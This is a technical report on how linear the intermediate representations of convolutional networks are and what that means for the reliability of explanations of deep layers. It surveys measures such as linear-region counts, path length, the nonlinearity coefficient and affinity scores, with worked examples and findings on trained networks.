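# Linearity of intermediate representations in convolutional networks and the reliability of explanations of deep layers

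## What a convolutional network computes and what it means to explain a layer

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images with small filters, whose values come from training on labelled examples. An image passes through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers and outputs a new one, which is that layer's representation of the image. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers, but training determines what each layer computes, so nobody knows in advance what the numbers in the middle layers stand for.

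Some methods for explaining a layer describe what a filter detects, and others mark the pixels that matter in a particular image. Both tasks are easy when the response being explained is linear, meaning a weighted sum of the pixels. (Strictly, a weighted sum plus a constant is "affine", but the literature mostly calls both linear.) A whole convolutional network is far from linear. Whether its representations become less linear with every layer, making explanations of the deepest layers less reliable, depends on what "linear" describes.

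### From pixels to class scores

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel by the weight on top of it, adds up the products and a constant, and then slides the filter along and repeats. This is convolution. Take a grey strip two pixels high and five wide, in which both rows read 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, so that a bright bar stands on a dark ground. Take a 2×2 filter with −1 in its left column and +1 in its right column, and a constant of zero. The filter fits over the strip in four positions:

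| Columns under the filter | Pixels in each row | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 and 4 | 5, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 5, 0 | −10 | 0 |

The last column shows the filter's output after the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is positive at the step from dark to bright and zero at the step from bright to dark.

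The outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel, and real layers have many channels. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2014) examines a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and applies 96 filters to it in the first layer, each 7 by 7 pixels. Filters in the second layer slide over all those channels together, so they can combine edges into corners. Below, "unit" means either a channel or a single number within one, depending on which response someone wants to explain.

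Most networks also use pooling, which replaces each small neighbourhood in a channel with its maximum or average. Pooling shrinks the arrays and, as Spielman and Zwolak (2026) note in *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?*, makes the representation more robust to small shifts of the image. Near the end, many networks average each channel over the whole image and compute a weighted sum of those averages for each class. These sums are the class scores, and a final function, softmax, turns them into probabilities.

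Depth is the number of layers in a network, and for a while it had a practical limit. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained plain networks on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The 34-layer network made more errors than the 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%). It also did worse on the training images, so overfitting was not the cause. They fixed this with residual connections, which add the input x of a block of layers to the function F(x) that the block computes, giving y = F(x) + x. When no change to the input is useful, the block can shrink F towards zero and pass the input along. With these connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%, and the team went on to train networks of 152 layers.

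Depth also widens the part of the image that can affect a unit, its receptive field. With 3×3 filters that move one pixel at a time, a first-layer unit depends on a patch 3 pixels wide, a second-layer unit on 5 and a tenth-layer unit on 21. Filters that move in larger steps speed this up, because a step of two pixels doubles what every later layer adds. For a chain of layers with filter widths k and step sizes s, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the width as

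r = 1 + Σₗ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

The receptive field of a unit in the final features is 195 pixels wide in AlexNet, an early network, 212 in the later VGG-16 and 483 in the 50-layer residual network. The usual input is 224 pixels wide, less than half the residual network's receptive field, so every input pixel can in principle affect every unit in that network's final features.

Pixels near the centre of a unit's receptive field influence it more than pixels at the edge, because they reach it along many more paths. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that in many cases this influence falls off from the centre like a bell curve. The width of the curve grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the nominal receptive field grows in proportion to the number of layers.

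### What the nonlinear steps change

Take out ReLU and maximum pooling, and depth stops mattering. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) works through the smallest case. Let a first layer compute two weighted sums of the pixels, u₁ = a₁·x + b₁ and u₂ = a₂·x + b₂, and let a second layer combine them into y = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + d. Substituting gives

y = (c₁a₁ + c₂a₂)·x + (c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ + d),

which is a single weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The same substitution works for any number of layers, as *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) sets out: without nonlinear activations, the entire network is one affine function.

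If a second layer sums the four filter outputs for the grey strip, the total without ReLU is 0 + 10 + 0 − 10 = 0. Without ReLU, the middle columns of any strip cancel and leave the last column minus the first, so pixel weights of −1, 0, 0, 0, +1 in each row fully describe the network. With ReLU the total is 10, because it counts rises in brightness from left to right and ignores falls. No fixed set of pixel weights can reproduce this, since brightening the middle column can raise the total, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the strip. Luo and colleagues state the general point in terms of derivatives: in a linear network, the effect of a small change to a pixel does not depend on the image. One map of weights therefore serves for all images, whereas a network with ReLUs may need a different map for each.

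Cold-atom physics provides a real example of the linear case. Spielman and Zwolak used a linear model to remove laser interference patterns from laboratory images. The model's components are themselves images, and a physicist can recognise the average laser beam in one and a diffraction ring in another. A nonlinear network removed the patterns slightly better, but it took far more effort to build and could not be interpreted in this way.

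Pixel weights describe how an output is computed, but they don't necessarily show which pixels contain information about the object. Suppose stray light adds the same unknown amount to two pixels, and only the first also receives light from the object. Subtracting the second pixel from the first recovers the object's brightness exactly. The weights, +1 and −1, predict the output for every image, yet the second pixel has a large weight and contains no information about the object. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, found that three popular methods for tracing a network's output back to the pixels (DeConvNet, Guided BackProp and LRP) do not produce the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model. Their requirement that a method work for linear models before anyone applies it to networks with millions of parameters seems right.

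### Cutting the network in two

To describe a single layer, we can split the network just after it into two functions. The layer's input map, h, takes the image x to the layer's activations, and its output map, g, takes those activations to the class scores. The whole network computes g(h(x)).

Every layer gives a different cut. After the first layer, h consists of one set of filters and one ReLU, and g contains the rest of the network. After the final averaging step in the networks of He and colleagues, it is the other way round: g is a single weighted sum per class, and every ReLU sits in h. Moving the cut deeper transfers nonlinear steps from g to h. (In a residual network the cut has to fall between blocks. Inside a block, the shortcut carries the earlier representation around it, and g would need both.)

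Channels at different depths respond to different features. In the network of Zeiler and Fergus, second-layer channels respond to corners and to edges with particular colours, third-layer channels to textures such as mesh or printed text, fourth-layer channels to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer channels to whole objects, such as keyboards, in many poses. The deep layers matter most to people who audit models, because they carry the object-level features closest to the decision. An auditor who suspects that a classifier tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them is more likely to find "snow" in the deep layers than among the edges of the first layer.

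### Two families of explanation

A filter-based explanation describes what a unit responds to in general. The simplest kind shows the image patches that activate a channel most strongly and leaves the viewer to work out what they share. Zeiler and Fergus did this with the top nine patches per channel. Viewers can miss the shared feature. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel appear to have little in common, but by tracing the activations back to the pixels, Zeiler and Fergus found that the channel responds to the grass in the background. Other filter-based explanations use a verbal label or a synthetic image optimized to activate the unit (feature visualization).

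An input-space explanation, or attribution, scores the pixels of one image by how much they contribute to a unit or to a class score. In a simple example called occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph, ran the network at each position, and recorded how far the probability of the correct class dropped. In their examples it dropped sharply when the square covered the object, which is good evidence that the classifier was using the object and not just its surroundings. The result for one photograph does not provide a rule for others.

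A viewer can draw the wrong conclusion from a grid of patches or a heat map. This report calls an explanation reliable if a user who has it can correctly predict how the unit or network behaves on relevant images, including images that weren't used to make the explanation. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) traces this idea, under the name "simulatability", to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), and tests it partly by asking people what a model will do with an edited version of an input. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, point out that the idea also explains why people regard a linear classifier as understood, because they can work out its answer for any input.

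Colin and colleagues based an experiment with 1,150 participants on the definition. Participants studied images with a classifier's outputs and, in some groups, an attribution map for each image. They then predicted the classifier's output on new images without maps. A method's usefulness is its users' accuracy divided by the accuracy of participants who trained without explanations, combined over three sessions, so 1 means no benefit. On a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background, occlusion maps scored 1.22 and the best method, Grad-CAM, scored 1.34. On a leaf classification task, six attribution methods scored between 1.05 and 1.13. On ImageNet photographs, half of which the network had misclassified, none of the six scored above 1.00, and occlusion scored 0.92.

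The same kind of map can therefore be reliable for one question and useless for another. The standard automatic checks, which delete the supposedly important pixels and test whether the score falls, did not predict which questions a map would be reliable for. A user's confidence is not a reliable guide either. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) reviews research finding that explanations change what people believe about a system, sometimes in the opposite direction to its actual performance.

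### Three things that "linear" can describe

Some direct evidence links linearity to reliability. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) reports a modest correlation (−0.36) between how far a unit departs from linear behaviour and how well people can interpret it. The argument that deep layers must be harder to explain because more ReLUs lie between them and the image concerns only h.

The strip from earlier, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, and its negative, 5, 5, 0, 0, 5, both contain edges. Their average is a uniform grey strip with no edges. No weighted sum of pixels can score both edged strips above the grey one, because the score of an average image is always the average of the scores. After the filter and ReLU, the four outputs add up to 10 for each edged strip and to 0 for the grey one. The step that made h nonlinear has therefore also made the edge detectable by a linear readout, which is a linear classifier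 trained on the layer's activations. If the network's task were to detect edges, g could simply sum the outputs.

*Origami in N dimensions* (2022) argues that an affine step can stretch, rotate or shear a set of representations, but cannot make two classes easier to separate with a linear classifier. Only the nonlinearity can do that, and the affine step positions the data where the nonlinearity will help.

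"Do representations become more nonlinear with depth?" is therefore three questions. The first is about h, the map from the image to the layer, which may be complicated overall but exactly affine within small sets of similar images (linear regions). The second is about g, the rest of the network, which has fewer steps when the chosen layer is deeper. The third is about how easily a linear readout can identify a class from the layer. For neural networks in general, it is unsettled whether this becomes easier or harder with depth. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) lists this as an open problem. Theory gives reasons to expect linear structure in the final layer, but experiments consistently find stronger linear structure in the layers before it.

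## Why stacking layers can make the map from the image more nonlinear

Every layer adds ReLUs to h, the map from the image to that layer's activations, and each ReLU can put a kink in h. How far h is from a weighted sum of the pixels depends on the weights and on how we measure the distance. Researchers use several measures, and the same function can be nearly linear by one and far from linear by another.

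### Four measures of nonlinearity

The most common measure of nonlinearity is the number of linear regions. h stays exactly affine as long as changes to the image don't switch any ReLU on or off. The on and off states divide the space of possible images into regions, each with its own affine function. If the regions are narrow, pixel weights computed at one image soon stop applying to its neighbours. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) gives the distance from an image x to the nearest boundary as the smallest value of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖ over all the ReLUs, where z(x) is the input to a ReLU and ∇z(x) is the gradient of that input with respect to the pixels.

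Path length measures how much h stretches and folds a curve. For a series of images x(t), such as a gradual fade from one photograph to another as t goes from 0 to 1, the path length is the length of the curve that the activations trace, ∫ ‖dh(x(t))/dt‖ dt. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as "trajectory length".

The nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) compares the slopes of a function with the range of its outputs. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, define it as

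NLC = √( E[Tr(J Σₓ Jᵀ)] / Tr(Σₕ) )

where J is the matrix of slopes of h at an image, Σₓ and Σₕ are the covariance matrices of the images and of the activations, Tr adds up the variances, and E averages over images. The numerator gives the change in activations we would predict if we moved away from an image by a typical distance and the slope never changed. The denominator gives how much the activations really vary. For an affine function the two agree, and the NLC is 1. At an NLC of 10 the prediction is ten times too large, so the slope at an image is typically a good guide for only about a tenth of the way.

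We can also fit the best affine function g to a unit's response and ask what share of the variance it captures:

R² = 1 − E[(h(x) − g(x))²] / Var(h(x))

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, applies this formula to a network's output and calls the result the linearity score. A score of 1 means the function is affine on the images used, and 0 means the best affine fit is no better than a constant.

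### Folding an interval

The tent function shows how quickly layers can build up kinks. For x between 0 and 1, let

T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½).

Below ½ only the first ReLU is on, so T(x) = 2x, which rises from 0 to 1. Above ½ both are on, so T(x) = 2x − 4(x − ½) = 2 − 2x, which falls back to 0. T maps each half of the interval onto the whole range from 0 to 1, so a second tent layer folds each half again. T(T(x)) has four pieces with slopes of ±4, and after k layers there are 2ᵏ pieces with slopes of ±2ᵏ. For example, the inputs 0.30 and 0.31 become 0.60 and 0.62, then 0.80 and 0.76, then 0.40 and 0.48, so the gap between them doubles with each layer.

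Ten such layers contain 20 ReLUs and produce 1,024 pieces. A single layer with 20 ReLUs would produce at most 21, because each ReLU can add only one kink.

Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the interval. The path length after k layers is 2ᵏ, because the slope has that magnitude everywhere. The outputs are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, so their variance equals that of the inputs, and the NLC is 2ᵏ too. The best affine fit is a flat line at ½, because the function is symmetric about the middle of the interval. R² is therefore 0 after the first layer and stays at 0 through the other nine, while the path length and the NLC double with every layer.

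Some other functions pull the measures further apart. T¹⁰ stands for ten tent layers in a row:

| Function on [0, 1] | Linear pieces | Path length | NLC | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,024·x | 1 | 1,024 | 1 | 1 |
| T(x) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| T¹⁰(x) | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0 |
| x + 0.1·T¹⁰(x)/1,024 | 1,024 | 1 | 1.005 | 1.00 |
| x + 0.1·T¹⁰(x) | 1,024 | 102 | 102 | 0.99 |

The function 1,024·x is a straight line, but it has a long path because path length increases with stretching as well as folding. The function in the fifth row has 1,024 pieces, but its slopes only alternate between 0.9 and 1.1, so for most purposes it is a straight line too. The last function never strays more than 0.1 from a straight line, yet its slopes alternate between about +103 and −101. It can be treated as linear for a rough summary over the whole interval, but relying on its slope at one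 point, as explanations based on gradients do, gives badly wrong results. A claim that depth makes h more nonlinear therefore needs to specify which measure of nonlinearity is being used.

A claim about linearity also has to specify the inputs. The tent function, for example, is exactly linear between 0 and ½ but not between 0 and 1. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, and its linearity score was about 0.65 on middle incomes but 0.29 on the poorest tenth. Even when the score is high, the affine approximation can be much less accurate than the network. A network that predicts medical insurance costs scored 0.92, so an affine function reproduced most of its behaviour. But that function predicted the real costs with an R² of only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear regression.

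### Layers that cancel out

More layers don't have to mean more nonlinearity. Let a layer hold two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and let the next layer subtract the second from the first. For x = 3 the result is 3 − 0 = 3, and for x = −3 it is 0 − 3 = −3. In general

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

The difference has no kink at zero, even though the layer does. Applying a hundred of these pairs in a row would still return x.

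Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, derive the general condition for kinks to cancel in a network with one hidden layer. All the ReLUs that switch in the same place have inputs that are multiples of the same function. Let cᵢ be the multiple for the i-th of these ReLUs and aᵢ the weight on its output. The kinks cancel exactly when the sum of aᵢcᵢ over the positive cᵢ equals the sum over the negative cᵢ. In the example, the two sums are 1·1 and (−1)·(−1), which both equal 1.

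A ReLU also adds no nonlinearity if its input never changes sign. For example, if a pixel x lies between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x + 1) − 1 equals x. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, count a ReLU as "used" only if the task's inputs cross its threshold and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight. Otherwise, it can be dropped or absorbed into the affine part of the network.

Cancellation also makes it less obvious what counts as a linear region. Stargalla and colleagues found six conflicting definitions in the literature. If each pattern of on and off units counts as a region, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has three, since both units are off at x = 0. A definition that ignores that single point gives two. If only changes in the output's slope count, there is one region, because the output equals x everywhere. In their example network with six ReLUs, the counts range from 3 to 7.

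Whether the number of regions can fall with depth depends on how regions are defined. *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that the number never falls from one layer to the next, but it counts regions using the boundaries of every ReLU so far, even those whose kinks a later layer has cancelled. That count can't fall, even if the function itself ends up with fewer affine pieces. Stargalla and colleagues show that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers has more than one affine piece is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

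### The largest possible number of regions

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Xiong, Huang and colleagues, 2020) calculates the maximum number of linear regions that a convolutional network without pooling can produce. Its smallest example has three input pixels and one layer of filters, each two pixels wide. With d filters, the maximum is d³ + d² + d + 1, which is 585 for eight filters. A fully connected layer, in which every unit depends on every pixel, can reach 697 regions, also with 16 ReLUs.

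Each further layer can split every region that already exists, so the limits multiply. For L layers the upper bound is

R ≤ R₁ · ∏ₗ₌₂ᴸ Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ C(Nₗ, i)

where R₁ is the maximum for the first layer, n is the number of input values, Nₗ is the number of ReLUs in layer l, and C(Nₗ, i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. The sum is the largest number of pieces into which Nₗ flat cuts can divide an n-dimensional space.

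In a network with a four-pixel strip as input and two layers, each with two filters two pixels wide, the first layer allows at most 55 regions. The second has four ReLUs, which can split each region into at most 16, so the two layers together allow at most 55 × 16 = 880. Xiong and colleagues also prove that some choice of weights gives at least 120. When they sampled two billion inputs to estimate the number, they found 261 regions.

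The lower bound grows exponentially with depth. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels and layers of 96 filters, each one pixel wide, every extra layer multiplies it by 32 to the power of 150,528, a number with more than 226,000 digits. If the same number of parameters goes into a single wide layer, the maximum grows only polynomially. For fully connected networks, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) likewise proved a lower bound on the maximum that is exponential in depth and polynomial in width. *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022) adds that wider layers, or activation functions with more kinks, can raise this maximum only polynomially.

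### The number of regions in a random network

A network reaches these maxima only with very particular weights. Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and constants of a network that computes a sawtooth like T¹⁰, and most of the pieces disappeared.

When a network's weights are all random, as they are at the start of training, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons, however they are arranged in layers. For exponential growth, the input to each new ReLU would have to cross zero repeatedly on every existing tooth. With random weights it crosses zero only a few times in total, so each ReLU adds a roughly constant number of kinks. The average distance from a point to the nearest region boundary shrinks no faster than one over the number of neurons. According to *When Deep Learning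 Meets Polyhedral Theory*, the average number of regions on higher-dimensional slices also grows similarly for deep and shallow networks, and in some experiments the shallow networks had slightly more.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, give an explicit formula for wide networks with a single input. It covers the usual way of setting random weights, He initialization, in which the variance of a weight is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. If the constants have variance 1, a ReLU in layer ℓ switches on average

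(2/π) · arctan(√(2/ℓ))

times between −1 and 1. That is 0.61 times in the first layer and 0.27 times in the tenth, so in this range the deeper ReLUs add fewer kinks. For ten layers of 100 ReLUs, the total comes to about 380. The 2014 lower bound guarantees that some other choice of weights for the same network would give at least 10²⁰ pieces.

Random weights are also unlikely to produce the opposite extreme, in which kinks disappear from the output. Özkan and Hirsch show that two kinks cancel exactly with probability zero. When a unit switches on or off, the output has no kink there only if every unit in some later layer is off, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ for a layer of n units.

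Less is known about convolutional networks. Xiong and colleagues proved that a single-layer convolutional network with random weights has, on average, the maximum number of linear regions. They left the average for deeper convolutional networks open, because a filter uses the same weights at every position, so the ReLUs are not independent.

### Path length and a missing 2

Raghu and colleagues argued that path length grows exponentially with depth in random networks. If the weights in a layer of k neurons have variance σ²/k, their lower bound for wide ReLU networks multiplies the length by about σ at every layer. He initialization corresponds to σ = √2, so ten layers should lengthen a path at least 32 times.

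The bound contained a mistake. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, found that a factor of 2 had dropped out in the last step of the proof, and the original authors agreed. The correct factor is about σ/2 per layer, so for ten layers the bound guarantees only that the path keeps 1/32 of its length. Hanin and colleagues then calculated the average itself. For a network with n₀ inputs, n_L outputs and hidden layers of widths nₗ, He initialization multiplies the length of a path by about

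√(n_L / n₀) · exp(−⅝ · Σₗ 1/nₗ)

times a constant close to 1. With as many outputs as inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the exponential is 0.94. The path gets slightly shorter with depth.

Larger weights make the expected length grow exponentially with depth. Making every weight and constant 10% larger multiplies it by 1.1 per layer, or by 117 over 50 layers. But much of this growth is stretching, which also gives the linear function 1,024·x a long path. In a ReLU network without constants, scaling up all the weights enlarges the output without moving any kinks.

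Growth in a path's length is better evidence of folding when the activation function has a limited range. The function tanh keeps every activation between −1 and 1, so a path can become very long only by turning back on itself. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) found that path length grows exponentially with depth in random networks whose weights are large enough to drive nearby inputs apart. In a network with one hidden tanh layer, the path's length can grow no faster than the square root of the layer's width, whatever the weights.

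Raghu and colleagues also followed a path through a randomly initialized convolutional network with ReLUs. The path lengthened at rates similar to those in fully connected layers, but the pooling layers shortened it.

### How the nonlinearity coefficient compounds

Stretching the output by a constant factor does not change the NLC, because the numerator and the denominator change by the same factor. If the inputs to a single ReLU follow a standard normal distribution, its slope is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, so the mean squared slope is 0.5. The variance of its output is ½ − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so its NLC is √(0.5/0.341) = 1.21.

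Philipp and Carbonell tested whether these contributions multiply from layer to layer. They measured the NLC of random fully connected networks with batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales the inputs of each unit to have mean 0 and variance 1. A network of depth 49 applies the activation function 48 times, so the prediction is the single-layer value to the power of 48:

| Activation function | Measured at depth 2 | Predicted at depth 49 | Measured at depth 49 |
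|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 1.03 | 2.25 | 3.06 |
| SELU | 1.05 | 5.21 | 7.06 |
| tanh | 1.09 | 50.2 | 59.9 |
| ReLU | 1.22 | 9,793 | 7,376 |

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. SELU is a straight line for positive inputs, like ReLU, but curves smoothly towards a lower limit for negative ones. The prediction was close for six of the eight functions tested but failed for the other two, which square their input and become unstable in deep networks.

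Nonlinearity compounds with depth by this measure, but the rate depends heavily on the activation function. By the same rule, a network with 49 sigmoid layers is about as nonlinear as one that applies ReLU six times.

The NLC also grows with depth in ReLU networks with He initialization and no batch normalization, even though the gradients stay stable. This is consistent with the result on path length, because Philipp and Carbonell found that the outputs for different inputs become more alike as such networks get deeper. If the path between the outputs for two images keeps most of its length while its end points move closer together, it must become more crooked. Path length alone does not measure this, but the NLC does, because it divides by the variation in the outputs.

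A low NLC also limits how far R² can fall. Philipp (2021), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, proves that for normally distributed inputs

NLC² = 1 + (1 − R²) · (NLCᵣ² − 1)

where NLCᵣ is the coefficient of whatever remains after subtracting the best affine fit. It is always at least √2, which means that 1 − R² can be no larger than NLC² − 1. An NLC of 1.05 therefore guarantees an R² of about 0.90 or more. A high NLC guarantees nothing about R², because the remainder may be small but very steep, as in the last row of the earlier table.

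### From possible networks to trained ones

*Model Complexity of Deep Learning* (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes what an architecture could compute (its expressive capacity) from what a network with particular weights does compute (its effective complexity). The formula ax² + bx + c can describe a parabola, but with a = 0 it is a straight line. Similarly, a network with ten layers of 100 ReLUs can have 10²⁰ linear regions, or just one if all the weights are zero. An upper bound on the number of regions applies to every network with that architecture, so it can't be used to determine how many regions a trained network has.

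Results for random weights are more informative because training starts from random weights, but the proofs depend on the weights being independent. Hanin and colleagues explain that the worst case for path length arises when the directions each layer stretches most line up with those the next layer stretches most. Independent random weights make this very unlikely. Training adjusts all the layers together, so it could line up these directions or produce exact cancellation, which random weights never do.

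People also don't use random architectures. Philipp found that networks reached their best accuracy on new data only if their NLC before training was between 1 and 5. A 49-layer ReLU network with an NLC of 7,376 is far outside that range. Philipp and Carbonell found lower NLCs in networks with skip connections, such as residual connections. The very deep networks that people train may therefore be much less nonlinear than you would expect from their number of layers.

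## How nonlinear the layers of trained networks are

A layer of a trained network can be nonlinear in two ways that people often confuse. The layer's own step may be a nonlinear function of the previous layer's output, and the accumulated map h, from the image to the layer, may be far from a weighted sum of the pixels. Strongly nonlinear steps can combine into a linear map, as when ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, and mildly nonlinear steps can combine into a very nonlinear map, as in the deep random networks that Philipp and Carbonell measured. Researchers have measured the nonlinearity of individual steps in many trained networks, but that of the accumulated map in very few.

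### A score for a single step

In *From Alexnet to Transformers*, Bouniot, Redko and colleagues (2023) use an affinity score to measure how nonlinear a layer's activation function is. They run images through a trained network and record the activation function's inputs, X, and outputs, Y. They then find the affine map T that best turns X into Y by giving X the same mean and covariance as Y. For a single unit, T rescales X to match the spread of Y and shifts it to match Y's mean.

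If the activation function acts as a straight line on these inputs, T(X) and Y have the same distribution. If it doesn't, some mismatch remains, which the team measures with the Wasserstein distance W₂. This is the typical (root-mean-square) distance that the values of T(X) would have to move to become distributed like Y, with the cheapest possible pairing of values. Dividing by an upper bound on that distance puts the score between 0 and 1:

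ρ = 1 − W₂(T(X), Y) / √(2 · Tr Σ_Y)

where Tr Σ_Y is the total variance of the outputs. A straight line scores 1, and lower scores mean a more nonlinear step.

Take a ReLU whose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.577, and the outputs have mean 0.25 and standard deviation 0.323, so T(x) = 0.559x + 0.25. The distance W₂ comes to 0.148 and the bound to 0.456, which gives a score of 0.68. The same ReLU scores very differently when its inputs shift:

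| Range of the inputs | Share of inputs above zero | Affinity score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 100% | 1 |
| −0.2 to 1.8 | 90% | 0.96 |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 0.68 |
| −1.8 to 0.2 | 10% | 0.27 |

How nonlinear a network's layers are therefore depends on its weights as well as its activation function, because the weights determine where the activation function's inputs fall. The score is also lopsided, since a ReLU that is nearly always on counts as almost linear, while one that is nearly always off counts as extremely nonlinear even though it mostly outputs zeros.

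The affinity score would not work for the accumulated map, because the Wasserstein distance compares two distributions and does not depend on which output belongs to which input. This is not a problem for a single ReLU, because its output never falls as its input rises, so the optimal pairing matches each input with its own output. But the tent function from the previous section maps inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 to outputs spread the same way. The best T leaves the inputs unchanged, so the distance is 0 and the score is a perfect 1, even though the function folds the interval in half.

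### From AlexNet to ConvNeXt

Bouniot and colleagues applied the score to 36 networks trained on ImageNet, using all 50,000 images of its validation set. They averaged each channel over the image to keep the calculation manageable, and found that this barely changed the scores. A network's "nonlinearity signature" is the list of scores for all its activation functions, in order of depth.

From AlexNet in 2012 to the EfficientNet models of 2019, the typical activation in leading vision networks became more linear while accuracy kept improving. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate the patches to one another instead of sliding filters over the image, broke this trend in 2020 and are the most nonlinear networks in the study. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network that borrows design practices from transformers, returned to a distribution of scores much like that of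 VGG-16, from 2014. Part of the difference between old and new networks may come from their activation functions. Vision transformers use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that stays nonlinear over a wider range of inputs. But ConvNeXt also uses GELU, so the activation function can't be the whole explanation.

Residual networks have a distribution with two peaks, one of them close to 1. To test whether the shortcuts cause this, the team trained the same 20-layer network with and without them, and the second peak appeared clearly only with them. The nearly linear activations are the ReLUs that follow the addition F(x) + x. The x in that sum has already passed through a ReLU, so it is never negative, and unless F subtracts a lot, the next ReLU changes little.

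The appendix plots the scores layer by layer, which makes it possible to look for a trend with depth:

| Network | Scores from early to late layers |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | Stable |
| VGG, 11 to 19 layers | Small variations, with the same pattern whatever the number of layers |
| GoogLeNet | Vary between 0.6 and 0.9 |
| ResNet, 18 to 152 layers | Alternate between nearly 1 after each addition and much lower inside the blocks, more distinctly in deeper networks |
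| DenseNet | One kind of activation stays close to linear throughout, and the layers that shrink the arrays bring the scores back up |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | More nonlinear early on, then gradually more linear |
| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | Flat, with a steep rise towards linear in the final layer |

The steps do not become steadily more nonlinear with depth in any of the convolutional families. The only gradual trend is in a transformer, whose steps become less nonlinear with depth.

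Training affects how linear the layers are, but the architecture seems to matter more. Before training, a VGG-16's linearity scores rose with depth until the last layers were almost perfectly linear. This fits Philipp and Carbonell's finding that the outputs for different inputs become more alike as random ReLU networks get deeper, since a ReLU whose input hardly varies rarely switches on or off. Training made the layers more nonlinear, some more than others. But 17 ResNet-50s trained in quite different ways, some without labels, had an average score of 0.76 with a standard deviation of only 0.04.

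Small differences between layers are less reliable than the broad pattern because they can depend on how linearity is measured. Bouniot and colleagues also fitted an ordinary linear regression from the inputs of each activation function to its outputs and computed R². The two measures ranked layers similarly in DenseNets, with a correlation of 0.85, but in ResNets the correlation was −0.48, so layers that look more linear by one measure tend to look less linear by the other.

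### How often the ReLUs switch

Janik and Witaszczyk (2020), in *Complexity for deep neural networks and other characteristics of deep feature representations*, ignore the size of the activations and record only whether each ReLU is on or off, since a ReLU that never switches adds no nonlinearity. They define the complexity of a layer with C channels as the entropy of its on and off states,

H = −Σ p(z₁, …, z_C) · log₂ p(z₁, …, z_C),

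where each z is 1 for on and 0 for off, and the sum runs over all possible patterns. A single ReLU that is on half the time contributes 1 bit. Sixteen such ReLUs contribute 16 bits if they switch independently, but only 1 bit if they always switch together.

Janik and Witaszczyk computed this for ResNet-56, a 56-layer residual network, trained on several datasets. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten classes, the complexity per channel rose from the early layers to the late ones and then fell in the final layers. They think it fell because the network has to merge its features into ten class scores, and the fall was much smaller on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. On coloured handwritten digits, an easier task, the complexity per channel barely changed with depth, so the trend can depend on the dataset even when the architecture is the same.

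Harder datasets also produced higher complexity in the last block of layers, because the ReLUs there switched more independently of one another. They did not switch more often, since they were on about half the time regardless of the dataset.

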